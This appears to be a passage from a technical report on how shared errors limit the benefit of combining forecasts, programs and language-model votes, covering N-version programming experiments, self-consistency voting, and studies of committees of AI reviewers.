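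Replacing the copies with different models helped much more. When five models from different developers each gave one answer, the average of those answers had an error 25.8% lower than that of the average member, and lower than that of the best. Even so, all ten models in the study erred in the same direction on 31.5% of the questions, or 19.1% after excluding questions with implausible reference answers. The figure would be 0.2% if each model were equally likely to err high or low, independently of the others.

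Giving copies different documents is another way to reduce the covariance. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) models each agent's error as $g$ times an error from public documents, which all agents read, plus $1-g$ times an error from the agent's own private documents. If the two kinds of error are independent and equally variable, the correlation between two agents' errors is $g^2/(g^2+(1-g)^2)$. This falls from 0.94 at $g = 0.8$ to 0.5 at $g = 0.5$ and 0.06 at $g = 0.2$. But dividing up the documents does not remove the agents' shared bias, which is a separate term in the paper's formula.

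Developers can also train for useful diversity directly. Negative correlation learning trains several networks together and rewards each one for being accurate and for differing from their mean prediction. *The Use of the Ambiguity Decomposition in Neural Network Ensemble Learning Methods* shows that the method uses Krogh and Vedelsby's identity. If the reward for differing has full weight, training minimises the networks' average individual error minus their diversity, which equals the squared error of their mean prediction. Adding noise to the predictions then doesn't help, because it raises the average individual error by more than it raises diversity.

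### Other ways of scoring a guess

The identity as stated applies to squared error. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues explain in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) that Wood and colleagues extended it in 2023 to a family of error measures called Bregman divergences. Each one measures how far a convex curve lies above its tangent line. The curve $x^2$ gives squared error, and another curve gives the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by $-\ln q$ for giving probability $q$ to the outcome that occurred.

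The averaging rule has to match the error measure. For the logarithmic score, this means averaging the logarithms of the odds, which combines forecasts of 90% and 50% into 75%. If the event happens, the two forecasters' average penalty is 0.399 and the combined forecast's is 0.288. If it does not happen, the penalties are 1.498 and 1.386. Combining the forecasts lowers the penalty by 0.112 in both cases, so here too the diversity term does not depend on whether the event happens.

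Majority voting has no such guarantee. A majority can be right less often than each of its members, as happened with the three classifiers in the previous section.

### Hong and Page's claim that diversity can beat ability

In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page made the separate claim that a randomly chosen group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best individual solvers. In their simulation, solvers search for the highest value on a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a random value. A solver has an ordered list of three step sizes and moves whenever one of those steps leads to a higher value. When it gets stuck, the next solver in the group continues from the same position, and the search ends when no solver can find a higher value. Ten randomly chosen solvers typically did better than the ten that performed best alone, because the best solvers tended to use similar steps and so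 got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem that assumes no solver always finds the best position, but wherever one solver gets stuck short of it, some other solver can improve. Suppose a very large pool contains many solvers of each type, and one type is better than all the others. A group of the best individual solvers from the pool then consists entirely of copies of that type, and it gets stuck wherever a single copy would. A large enough group drawn at random contains all the types needed to reach the best position.

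The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem has little content, because its assumptions already ensure that a sufficiently varied group succeeds and a group of copies does not. Thompson also attributed the simulation result to randomness instead of diversity. Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain it, because a random draw helps only by usually selecting solvers with different step sizes. Ten identical solvers would do no better than one, even if they were drawn at random. In the same year, Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues showed that the result depends on the problem. The group of best solvers can outperform the randomly drawn group when neighbouring positions have similar values, so that skill on one problem carries over to another.

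Thompson is right that the theorem can't show how often real groups satisfy its assumptions. But the theorem's treatment of copies is sound. If one copy is stuck, others that search in the same way are stuck too.

The claim also requires a group that can recognise a better solution when a member finds one, which is not possible by averaging alone. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, at least one of 30 answers from the same model was within a factor of ten of the truth on 57% of the Fermi problems, but the average of the 30 was that close on only 33%.

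### Averaged forecasts by language models

The Brier score is the usual measure of a probability forecast. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Because the score is a squared error, the diversity prediction theorem applies to it exactly.

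*ForecastGym* (2026), published in November 2026, compared the mean forecast of four language models with the price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. On the last forecast for each question, the scores were:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.217 |
| Mean of the four models | 0.219 |
| Median of the four models | 0.215 |
| Half models' mean, half market price | 0.189 |
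| One fifth models' mean, four fifths market price | 0.179 |
| Market price | 0.176 |

Averaging the models did no better than using the best one. Mixing in the market price helped, but neither mixture beat the market alone.

The weighted form of the identity explains why. If the models' mean has weight $w$, the score of the mixture is

$$w\,S_{\text{models}} + (1-w)\,S_{\text{market}} - w(1-w)\,D,$$

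where $D$ is the average squared gap between the two forecasts. The equal mixture's score implies that $D$ is about 0.034, a typical gap of 18 percentage points. With this value, the formula gives 0.179 for the other mixture, which is what *ForecastGym* measured. A small weight on the weaker forecast improves the result only if the difference between the two scores is less than $D$. Here the difference is 0.043, so although the models often disagreed with the market, no positive weight on them would have helped.

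A bias shared by all the models would limit the gain from averaging them. *ForecastGym*'s comparison of averages does not measure such a bias, but Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found one among 24 models in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They asked the models about events in simulated cities and estimated the true probabilities by running each simulation 1,000 times from the same starting point. On 940 questions about rare events, the true probability averaged 1.5%, but the models' mean forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. An average cannot be lower than its lowest member, so averaging these models could not bring the mean forecast below 5%. The models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and the more capable ones overestimated less. For events of middling probability in the same simulation, some models were too high and others too low, and averaging can partly cancel such errors.

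Leading models also share biases about people. In *HouseholdBench*, Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict what share of a hypothetical 10% rise in income a household would spend or donate. The median household answered 5%, while three leading models from two companies predicted 30–40%.

Averaging several runs of one model reduces the noise in its forecasts. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) averaged ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search, which improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. If the single run was typical, the noise formula implies that averaging unlimited runs would improve the score only to about 0.141.

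Different models can add more, but simple averages of their forecasts seldom beat the best model available. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested 1,121 pairs of models, each weaker than the strongest model in its comparison group. The simple average did at least as well as both members in 66% of pairs, but matched or beat the strongest model in only 6%. Weights learned from past questions raised these figures to 96% and 28%. The learned weights didn't have to add up to 1, so they could also scale down forecasts that were generally too high, which a simple average can't do.

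A model's value to a group depends on both its own accuracy and how much it shares the others' errors. Aitchison and colleagues searched for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five models. Grok 4 ranked third on its own, but leaving it out of the best team lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, whose forecasts closely resembled each other, lowered the score by less than 0.1. The researchers selected and scored the team on the same 113 questions, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

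In Douven's study, the plain average of 15 models' forecasts scored 0.313 on 94 questions settled after all the models had finished training, which is worse than always saying 50%. A logistic regression that learned a weight for each model from earlier questions did better, scoring 0.241. It gave nine of the models negative weights, so a high forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. Subtracting one model's forecast from another's can cancel an error they share, which averaging would leave in place.

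## Twenty-seven programs written from one specification

Software engineers had to deal with shared errors decades before anyone combined language models. Running one program on three computers protects against a broken computer, but not against a mistake in the program, which all three computers repeat. N-version programming addresses such mistakes by having several programmers or teams each write a version of the program from the same specification, without consulting one another. The system runs every version on each input and uses the output that most versions agree on.

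The method depends on the versions failing independently. If they do, and each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson report in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that some advocates argued each version could therefore be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and that someone even suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. The Airbus A310 already used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps.

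### The experiment

Knight and Leveson suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on a hard problem even when they work alone. In 1986 they published an experiment in which 27 students from advanced computer science classes each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Nine students were at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks fifteen conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and determines whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any reference book but not each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random test cases. The set was different for each program because a single set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared.

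Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program. Each program produced 241 yes-or-no values per input, and a single wrong value counted as a failure. The inputs represented unusual radar events, and they estimated that a million such events would correspond to about twenty years of use.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. On average, a program failed on 702 inputs. But the failures often fell on the same inputs:

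| Programs failing on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

Altogether, at least two programs failed on 1,255 inputs. If program $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and failures are independent, the probability of at least two failures on an input is one minus the probabilities of no failure and of exactly one:

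$$P_{\text{more}} = 1-\prod_i(1-p_i)-\sum_i p_i\prod_{j\neq i}(1-p_j).$$

If the programs failed independently, their measured failure rates would predict about 126 such inputs in a million, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed number was 100.5 standard deviations higher. Knight and Leveson's threshold for rejecting independence at the 99% confidence level was 2.33 standard deviations.

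Voting still prevented most errors. The counts in the table imply that, on average, a majority vote among three programs was wrong on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with 702 for a single program and about one if the programs had failed independently. No more than eight programs failed on any input, so a vote among all 27 would have been right every time. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, warn against relying on such averages, because some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

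About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0° or 180°, and more than one student overlooked one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. The students gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

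### Criticism and reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They said the process for writing the 27 programs was casual, the testing was inadequate, and the problem was too small to leave much room for diversity. They also said their own experiments had produced different results.

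Knight and Leveson pointed out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The students had tested their programs before the 200-case check, which served only to keep unsuitable programs out of the experiment. The specification was six pages long, compared with 64 pages in a later UCLA study, because it left the choice of algorithms to the programmers. The UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which made the programs more alike.

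None of the UCLA experiments had tested whether programs fail independently, so the critics had no contrary result. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, tested independence on 20 programs written at four universities and also rejected it. In that experiment, an average program failed on 0.6% of inputs and an average group of three failed on 0.02%.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem, and that reliability calculations that assume it may therefore be far too optimistic. The evidence supports this, but it does not settle whether N-version programming is worth the effort, because almost none of the university experiments compared it with putting the same effort into testing or verifying a single program.

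### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that failures can coincide even when the programmers work in complete isolation. They treat writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that a given process might produce. The process includes the specification, the kind of people who write the programs and the methods they use. Let $t(x)$ be the chance that a program from this process fails on input $x$. If two programmers work separately, both of their programs fail on that input with probability $t(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

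$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \mathrm{E}[t^2] = (\mathrm{E}[t])^2+\mathrm{Var}(t),$$

where $\mathrm{E}$ is the average over inputs. The second step is just the definition of variance. The squared average is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Two programs from one process therefore can't do better than independence on average, although a particular pair may happen to fail on different inputs.

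This is the model with one shared cause from earlier in the report, and the cause here is the input. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. Knight and Leveson were puzzled at first to find that these faults could be in unrelated parts of the code. Researchers who study panels of language models still disagree about whether to count overlap caused by hard questions as dependence.

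In Knight and Leveson's experiment, an average pair of programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million. The squared average failure rate accounts for only 0.5 of these, and the variance accounts for the rest. The error correlation was still only about 0.02. Three such programs count as 2.9 independent ones under the formula for the effective number of votes, but their majority was wrong more than thirty times as often as independence predicts. When failures are this rare, independent programs almost never fail together, so even a weak correlation causes most of the joint failures.

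In one example that Eckhardt and Lee calculated for systems that must be extremely reliable, the average program fails on about two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. If programs failed independently, a vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but because some inputs in the example are harder than others, it takes seventeen.

### Programs from two different processes

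Engineers can try to make versions fail on different inputs by requiring different programming languages, methods or tests. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. If processes $A$ and $B$ have difficulties $t_A(x)$ and $t_B(x)$, one program from each will fail together with probability

$$\mathrm{E}[t_A t_B] = \mathrm{E}[t_A]\,\mathrm{E}[t_B]+\mathrm{Cov}(t_A,t_B).$$

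A covariance replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one process tend to be easy for the other, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose there are two equally common types of input. A program from process $A$ fails on 10% of the first type and never on the second, and a program from process $B$ does the reverse. Each program therefore fails on 5% of all inputs. The inputs that cause failure vary at random from program to program, so $t_A$ is 0.1 on every input of the first type.

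| Pair | Calculation | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| One program run twice | 0.5 × 0.1 | 5% |
| Two programs from process $A$ | 0.5 × 0.1² | 0.5% |
| Two independent programs | 0.05² | 0.25% |
| One program from each process | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 × 0.1 | 0% |

The variance of $t_A$ is 0.25%, which makes the joint failure rate twice what it would be if failures were independent. The covariance of $t_A$ and $t_B$ is −0.25%, which reduces the joint failure rate to zero.

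Using different processes doesn't guarantee such a result. If both processes had trouble with the first type of input, a mixed pair would fail together 0.5% of the time, just like two programs from one process. But mixing is never worse than the average of the two unmixed choices. Because $(t_A-t_B)^2$ is never negative, $\mathrm{E}[t_A t_B]$ is at most the average of $\mathrm{E}[t_A^2]$ and $\mathrm{E}[t_B^2]$. Mixing can still be worse than using two programs from the better process if the other process is much less reliable.

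Using two copies of one AI model with the same context is like running one program twice. Sampling randomness helps slightly, because one copy can be right when the other is wrong. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time overall, and all its errors come from questions that it gets wrong 80% of the time. Two copies will then both be wrong 4% of the time, rather than 5%.

Two models correspond to two programs from one process if they share a training recipe and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. $t(x)$ is then the share of such models that get question $x$ wrong. The 0.5% in the table depends on errors varying from one training run to the next. If every run produced a model with the same errors, $t(x)$ would always be 0 or 1, and two retrained models would fail together 5% of the time, as often as exact copies.

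Models trained by different recipes correspond to programs written by different processes. They may err together less often than they would if their errors were independent, but only if different recipes make different questions hard. Overlapping training data makes this less likely.

### Programs written by language models

Language models make it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, AI systems that write and run code. They combined five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program from the original specification. Forty-eight programs passed the 200-case check and were then run on a million random inputs.

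More than half of the 48 programs never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometry error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, the smallest containing circle is smaller than the one through all three points. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

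Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs. Voting reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. Ron and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But most of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program that failed on 10,469 inputs. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. On those inputs, a single program was wrong 37.5% of the time and a majority of three 31%, so voting reduced the average for these failures only from 157 to 131. Larger groups would do better, and a vote among all 48 would have been right on every input, because fewer than half of the programs made the mistake.

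Each configuration wrote only one program, so the experiment doesn't show how much programs from the same model overlap. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured this with twelve models and 224 programming-contest problems. Each model wrote five programs per problem for every combination of five languages and three prompt styles. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, each model is a process, and its programs are draws from that process.

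After discarding programs that failed three basic tests, the researchers counted a program, or a majority vote, as correct only if it passed every remaining test for the problem. Single programs were correct 88% of the time, majorities of three 90% and majorities of five 91%. They then compared the gain from voting with the gain that independent failures would have produced:

| Versions that vote | Share of the independent gain, three versions | Share of the independent gain, five versions |
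|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 27% | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |
| All in one language | 37% | 37% |
| In at least two languages | 44% | 44% |
| All from one style of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 44% | 44% |

Changing the model made the largest difference and changing the prompt the smallest, even though one of the prompts asked for unconventional solutions. This agrees with the theory, since a new prompt does not change the weights. For all twelve models, groups of three achieved a larger share of the possible gain when they included other models' programs.

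Even the pair of models whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, failed on the same tests more often than expected by chance, so no pair produced the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller showed to be possible. Voting among programs from these two models achieved 59% of the independent gain with three versions and 69% with five. Failures overlapped more in pairs of weaker models. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, was correct 97% of the time, but GPT-OSS alone was correct 98%. Newer models have overtaken those in both studies, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

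Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, which was to determine which values on a grid are connected, 34 of these programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw. They relied on overall quantities such as the grid's size instead of how the values were arranged.

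## One model asked many times, compared with a committee of different models

The simplest way to form a committee of AI voters is to ask one model the same question several times. This can raise scores a great deal, even though every voter has the same weights. How much it helps depends on how much the model's mistakes vary from one answer to the next.

### Self-consistency

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard method for asking one model many times. It built on chain-of-thought prompting, which shows a model worked examples so that it writes out its reasoning before answering. Models had usually taken the most probable next piece of text at every step, which produces a single chain of reasoning. Self-consistency samples many chains at random and returns the most common final answer, regardless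 of the reasoning behind it. With 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

Their explanation is that different correct chains of reasoning lead to the same answer, while faulty chains go wrong in different ways and lead to different answers. The correct answer can then win with much less than half of the votes. On yes-or-no questions it needs more than half, because all the wrong votes go to the same answer. PaLM-540B gained 6.3 percentage points from voting on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, compared with 17.9 on GSM8K, although the two sets also differ in other ways.

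### What unlimited voting can achieve

Let $p_q(a)$ be the probability that one call to the model gives answer $a$ to question $q$. Calls with the same context are independent random draws, so by the law of large numbers the share of calls that give answer $a$ approaches $p_q(a)$. If one answer is more probable than all the others, it eventually wins the vote. Call this answer $a_q^*$ and the correct answer $c_q$. Averaged over all questions,

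$$\text{accuracy of one call} = \mathrm{E}_q\bigl[p_q(c_q)\bigr], \qquad \text{accuracy of unlimited voting} = \Pr_q\bigl(a_q^* = c_q\bigr).$$

Voting therefore removes lucky draws as well as unlucky ones, and only systematic error remains.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) shows how quickly this happens. If there are $m$ possible answers and the most probable one leads the next by $\gamma$, then $K$ calls return it with probability at least

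$$1-(m-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}.$$

*Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from fact-checking, with four possible verdicts on a claim. GPT-3.5 gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time. Because the wrong verdict leads by 22 percentage points, a vote of 200 calls returns it at least 97% of the time, which makes the vote less accurate than a single call.

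Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, used existing records of repeated answers to measure the limit of voting. In one set, the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised this to 45% after about 64 answers, and further answers added little. The correct answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems, so on almost half of them the model produced the right answer but it lost the vote. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 77% of the time on one attempt and 87% after voting, although its 10,000 answers to each problem always included a correct one.

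The competition problems also show how much voting depends on errors being spread across different answers. The model was right more than half of the time on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the vote's correct answers therefore came from problems where the model was usually wrong but its wrong answers varied. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) isolates this effect in an example with three possible answers, where the correct one has probability 0.4. If the remaining 0.6 all goes to one wrong answer, a vote of three calls is right 35.2% of the time, and a vote with unlimited calls is never right. If the two wrong answers have probability 0.3 each, three calls are right 42.4% of the time, and unlimited calls are always right.

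A method that could recognise the correct answer among the samples would do better than counting votes, but only when at least one sample is correct. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), majority votes over 16 responses were right 78.4% of the time across three models, and only 43% of the wrong votes had a correct response among the 16. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, tested a model that compares chains of reasoning at the points where they diverge. On GSM8K, it picked the correct answer in 65% of the cases where a minority of agents was right and the majority vote was wrong.

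### When more calls lower accuracy

Consider two models that are each right 65% of the time on yes-or-no questions. The first has a 0.8 chance of being right on 70% of questions and a 0.3 chance on the rest. The second has a 0.95 chance on 40% of questions and a 0.45 chance on the rest. Unlimited voting is right exactly where the chance is above one half, so it lifts the first model to 70% and lowers the second to 40%. The path to these limits is not straight:

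| Calls per question | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 69.2% | 65.2% |
| 9 | 71.6% | 62.7% |
| 25 | 70.5% | 58.4% |
| 101 | 70.0% | 49.4% |
| No limit | 70% | 40% |

The formula for adding two voters, from the first section, explains why accuracy rises and then falls. On a question where the model is right with probability $q$, the $k$th added pair changes accuracy in proportion to $[q(1-q)]^k(2q-1)$. In the first model, the first pair gains 0.7 × 0.16 × 0.6 = 0.067 on the easier questions and loses 0.3 × 0.21 × 0.4 = 0.025 on the harder ones, a ratio of 2.7. Each further pair multiplies this ratio by 0.16/0.21, which reduces it by about a quarter. The fifth pair, which takes the vote from nine calls to eleven, therefore does slightly more harm than good. The model's accuracy on the easier questions is further from one half, so their votes settle sooner,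 while the harder ones keep getting worse.

Chen and colleagues derived the best number of calls for this kind of mixture. If a share $\alpha$ of questions has chance $p_1$ above one half and the rest have chance $p_2$ below it, and accuracy first rises and then falls, the peak is at the odd number nearest to

$$K^* = 2\,\frac{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)}.$$

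This gives 9.2 for the first model and 2.2 for the second, which correspond to nine and three calls. Chen and colleagues also found the pattern in practice. On 500 fact-checking questions, the accuracy of voting with GPT-3.5 rose and then fell as they increased the number of calls from 2 to 1,000. With more calls, accuracy rose steadily on the easy questions and fell steadily on the hard ones.

Liu later worked out every accuracy curve that majority voting can produce on yes-or-no questions. Accuracy can also dip before it rises. Suppose that, out of 24 questions, a model is always right on 14, right with probability 0.6 on five and right with probability 0.2 on the other five. A single call is right 75% of the time. A majority vote is right 74.0% of the time with three calls and 73.8% with five, but accuracy approaches 79.2% as the number of calls grows without limit. A developer who stopped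 testing at five calls would conclude that voting harms this model. Liu proves that no fixed set of tests, each using a finite number of calls, can determine the accuracy of unlimited voting for every possible model.

An earlier paper by Liu, *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026), shows that asking each test question twice narrows the range of possible voting accuracies. The share of questions on which both answers are right determines the error correlation, and the paper derives the range that remains. It can still be wide. The two models in the table have similar error correlations across questions, 0.23 and 0.26, but voting eventually raises one model's accuracy by five points and lowers the other's by 25.

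### Li and Hai's measurements

Li and Hai's *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, from July 2026, compares repeated answers from one model with answers from different models on the same cases. They used 28 models. Twenty were open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from ten families. The other eight came from eight companies' online services and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model acted as a reviewer who had to approve or reject an item in one word. There were four tasks:

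| Task | Items | What the reviewer should reject |
|---|---|---|
| Fact verification | 400 | Claims that the given evidence contradicts |
| Mathematics | 400 | Solutions with one planted arithmetic error |
| Code review | 357 | Programs altered so that they fail an official test |
| Truthfulness | 400 | Answers that repeat a common misconception |

Every model voted on every item four times, once at temperature 0 and three times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 174,384 votes. Li and Hai estimated each model's accuracy and the latent correlation between each pair of voters, separately for items that deserved approval and items that did not. To predict committee performance, they made these estimates from the odd-numbered items only, then tested the predictions on the even-numbered items.

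Different models shared fewer errors than copies of one model did, but they were still far from independent. Repeated votes by one model had a median latent correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking a majority of three such votes reduced loss by only 0.001 on average. Loss is the share of good items rejected plus the share of bad items approved, with the second share weighted by how common and how harmful bad items are. Open-weight models from different families had an average latent correlation of 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones.

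Pairs of models from the same family were not clearly more or less correlated than pairs from different families. On bad items, their average correlation was lower, at 0.48 compared with 0.60. But the two groups differed in ability and in the tasks for which Li and Hai could estimate a correlation. After they adjusted for these differences, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

Ninety per cent of the correlations between open-weight models from different families lay between 0.24 and 0.85. To show what such correlations imply for large committees, Li and Hai applied the one-factor formula from earlier in the report to agents who are each right 80% of the time. As the committee grows without limit, the error rate of its majority vote approaches 4.3% at a correlation of 0.24, which is 21% of a single agent's error rate. At 0.85, it approaches 18.1%, or 90% of a single agent's rate.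 *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, derives the same limit.

These percentages describe an idealised committee whose members are all equally accurate and equally correlated. Li and Hai also enlarged real committees of different models from three members to 25. Loss fell by 21% in fact verification, 13% in code review and 11% in truthfulness, but rose by 3% in mathematics. Many of the smaller models did little better than chance at finding the planted errors, so enlarging a committee often added voters who did not meet Condorcet's competence premise.

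### Choosing how many approvals to require

A committee of $n$ members can require any number of approvals $k$, not just a simple majority, and the best $k$ depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that three independent reviewers each approve 90% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones, that good and bad proposals are equally common, and that approving a bad one does four times as much harm as rejecting a good one. A majority rule rejects 2.8% of good proposals and approves 10.4% of bad ones, for a loss of 0.028 + 4 × 0.104 = 0.44. Requiring all three approvals rejects 27.1% of good proposals but approves only 0.8% of bad ones, which reduces the loss to 0.30. If the three reviewers always voted alike, either rule would give a loss of 0.90, the same as a single reviewer.

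Li and Hai compared three ways to choose the threshold, averaging results over committees of three to nine members and five cost ratios. The average loss, multiplied by 100, was 60.25 with a simple majority. Choosing the threshold according to costs, but treating errors as independent, reduced it to 52.50. Accounting for the measured correlations as well reduced it to 50.77. About 82% of the total improvement came from weighing costs and only 18% from modelling correlation, even though the two cost-based methods chose different thresholds in 41% of cases.

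Correlation mattered more for predicting how well a committee would do. The model with correlations explained 96.7% of the variation in loss on the test items, compared with 84.0% for the model that assumed independence. Developers who only need a reasonable threshold can get most of the benefit from the simpler model, but they can't safely ignore shared errors when estimating how often the committee will fail.

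Choosing a better threshold did little for committees made up of one model's repeated votes. The full method reduced their loss by 2% relative to simple majority, compared with 20% for committees that included different models. When voters nearly always agree, most thresholds lead to the same decisions.

### One-word votes and votes after reasoning

Repeated votes produced a gain of 0.001 for Li and Hai's reviewers, compared with 17.9 percentage points for PaLM. The difference is partly because the reviewers had only two options, so all wrong votes on an item went to the same answer. They also answered in one word, with reasoning turned off. In self-consistency, the model samples a long chain of reasoning, and randomness at any step can change the answer. A one-word verdict involves only one random draw, and if the model gives one verdict a probability near 1, repeated draws are almost always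 the same.

To check this, Li and Hai let five models reason before voting on 200 of the fact-verification items. The latent correlation between repeated votes by one model on bad items fell from 1.00 to 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.98). This estimate comes from only four models, because the fifth model's votes did not allow one. In a pool of different models that also reasoned, the correlation was 0.38 on the same task. For agents who are right 80% of the time, the one-factor formula implies that unlimited voting leaves 87% of the errors if one model casts all the votes, and 43% if different models do.

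Reasoning did not clearly make errors less correlated among the eight models accessed through online services. Their average correlation on bad items in the truthfulness task was 0.78 without reasoning and 0.76 with it. In fact verification, the figures were 0.90 and 0.84, but the first is based on three pairs of models and the second on one pair. If these figures are typical, a committee of leading models from different companies may not be much more diverse than repeated calls to one of them.

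The study has other limits. Li and Hai could not estimate correlations for models that approved or rejected nearly everything, which removed many pairs in mathematics and code review. They estimated the correlations separately and had to adjust 77% of the committees' correlation tables because no set of votes could have produced them. The test items came from the same four datasets as the items used for estimation, so the thresholds might not transfer to new kinds of work. The open-weight models had at most 35 billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently.

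Identical calls also added little in work on legal documents. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), taking a majority vote over three identical calls changed the accuracy of four models by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points. Using a different prompt or presentation for each call improved accuracy by 0.19 to 1.11 points on the same 30 items, but lowered it for at least two of the models on another 93 items.

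### A strong model or a mixed committee

A developer with a fixed number of calls can give them all to the best model or spread them over several models. Spreading them reduces the correlation but usually also lowers average competence. Under the one-factor formula, with the correlations that Li and Hai measured after reasoning, an unlimited committee of different models that are each right 80% of the time is wrong in 8.6% of cases. One model that is right 90% of the time, asked an unlimited number of times, is wrong in 7.6%, so here the ten extra points of competence lower the error rate slightly more than the whole drop in correlation does.

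Results in competition mathematics are similar. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested whether assigning a different reasoning strategy to each attempt, such as working backwards or starting with small cases, would make one model's errors less correlated and so improve the vote. It did not, and no prompt change moved the score by more than about two points. With eight attempts per problem, switching from gpt-oss-20b to the larger gpt-oss-120b raised the score from 31.0 to 39.3. Giving the smaller model 32 attempts lowered its score to 26, because each attempt then had less time.

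A mixed committee can also do worse than its best member when the models share misconceptions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But on average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option, so their errors did not scatter as the faulty chains in self-consistency do.

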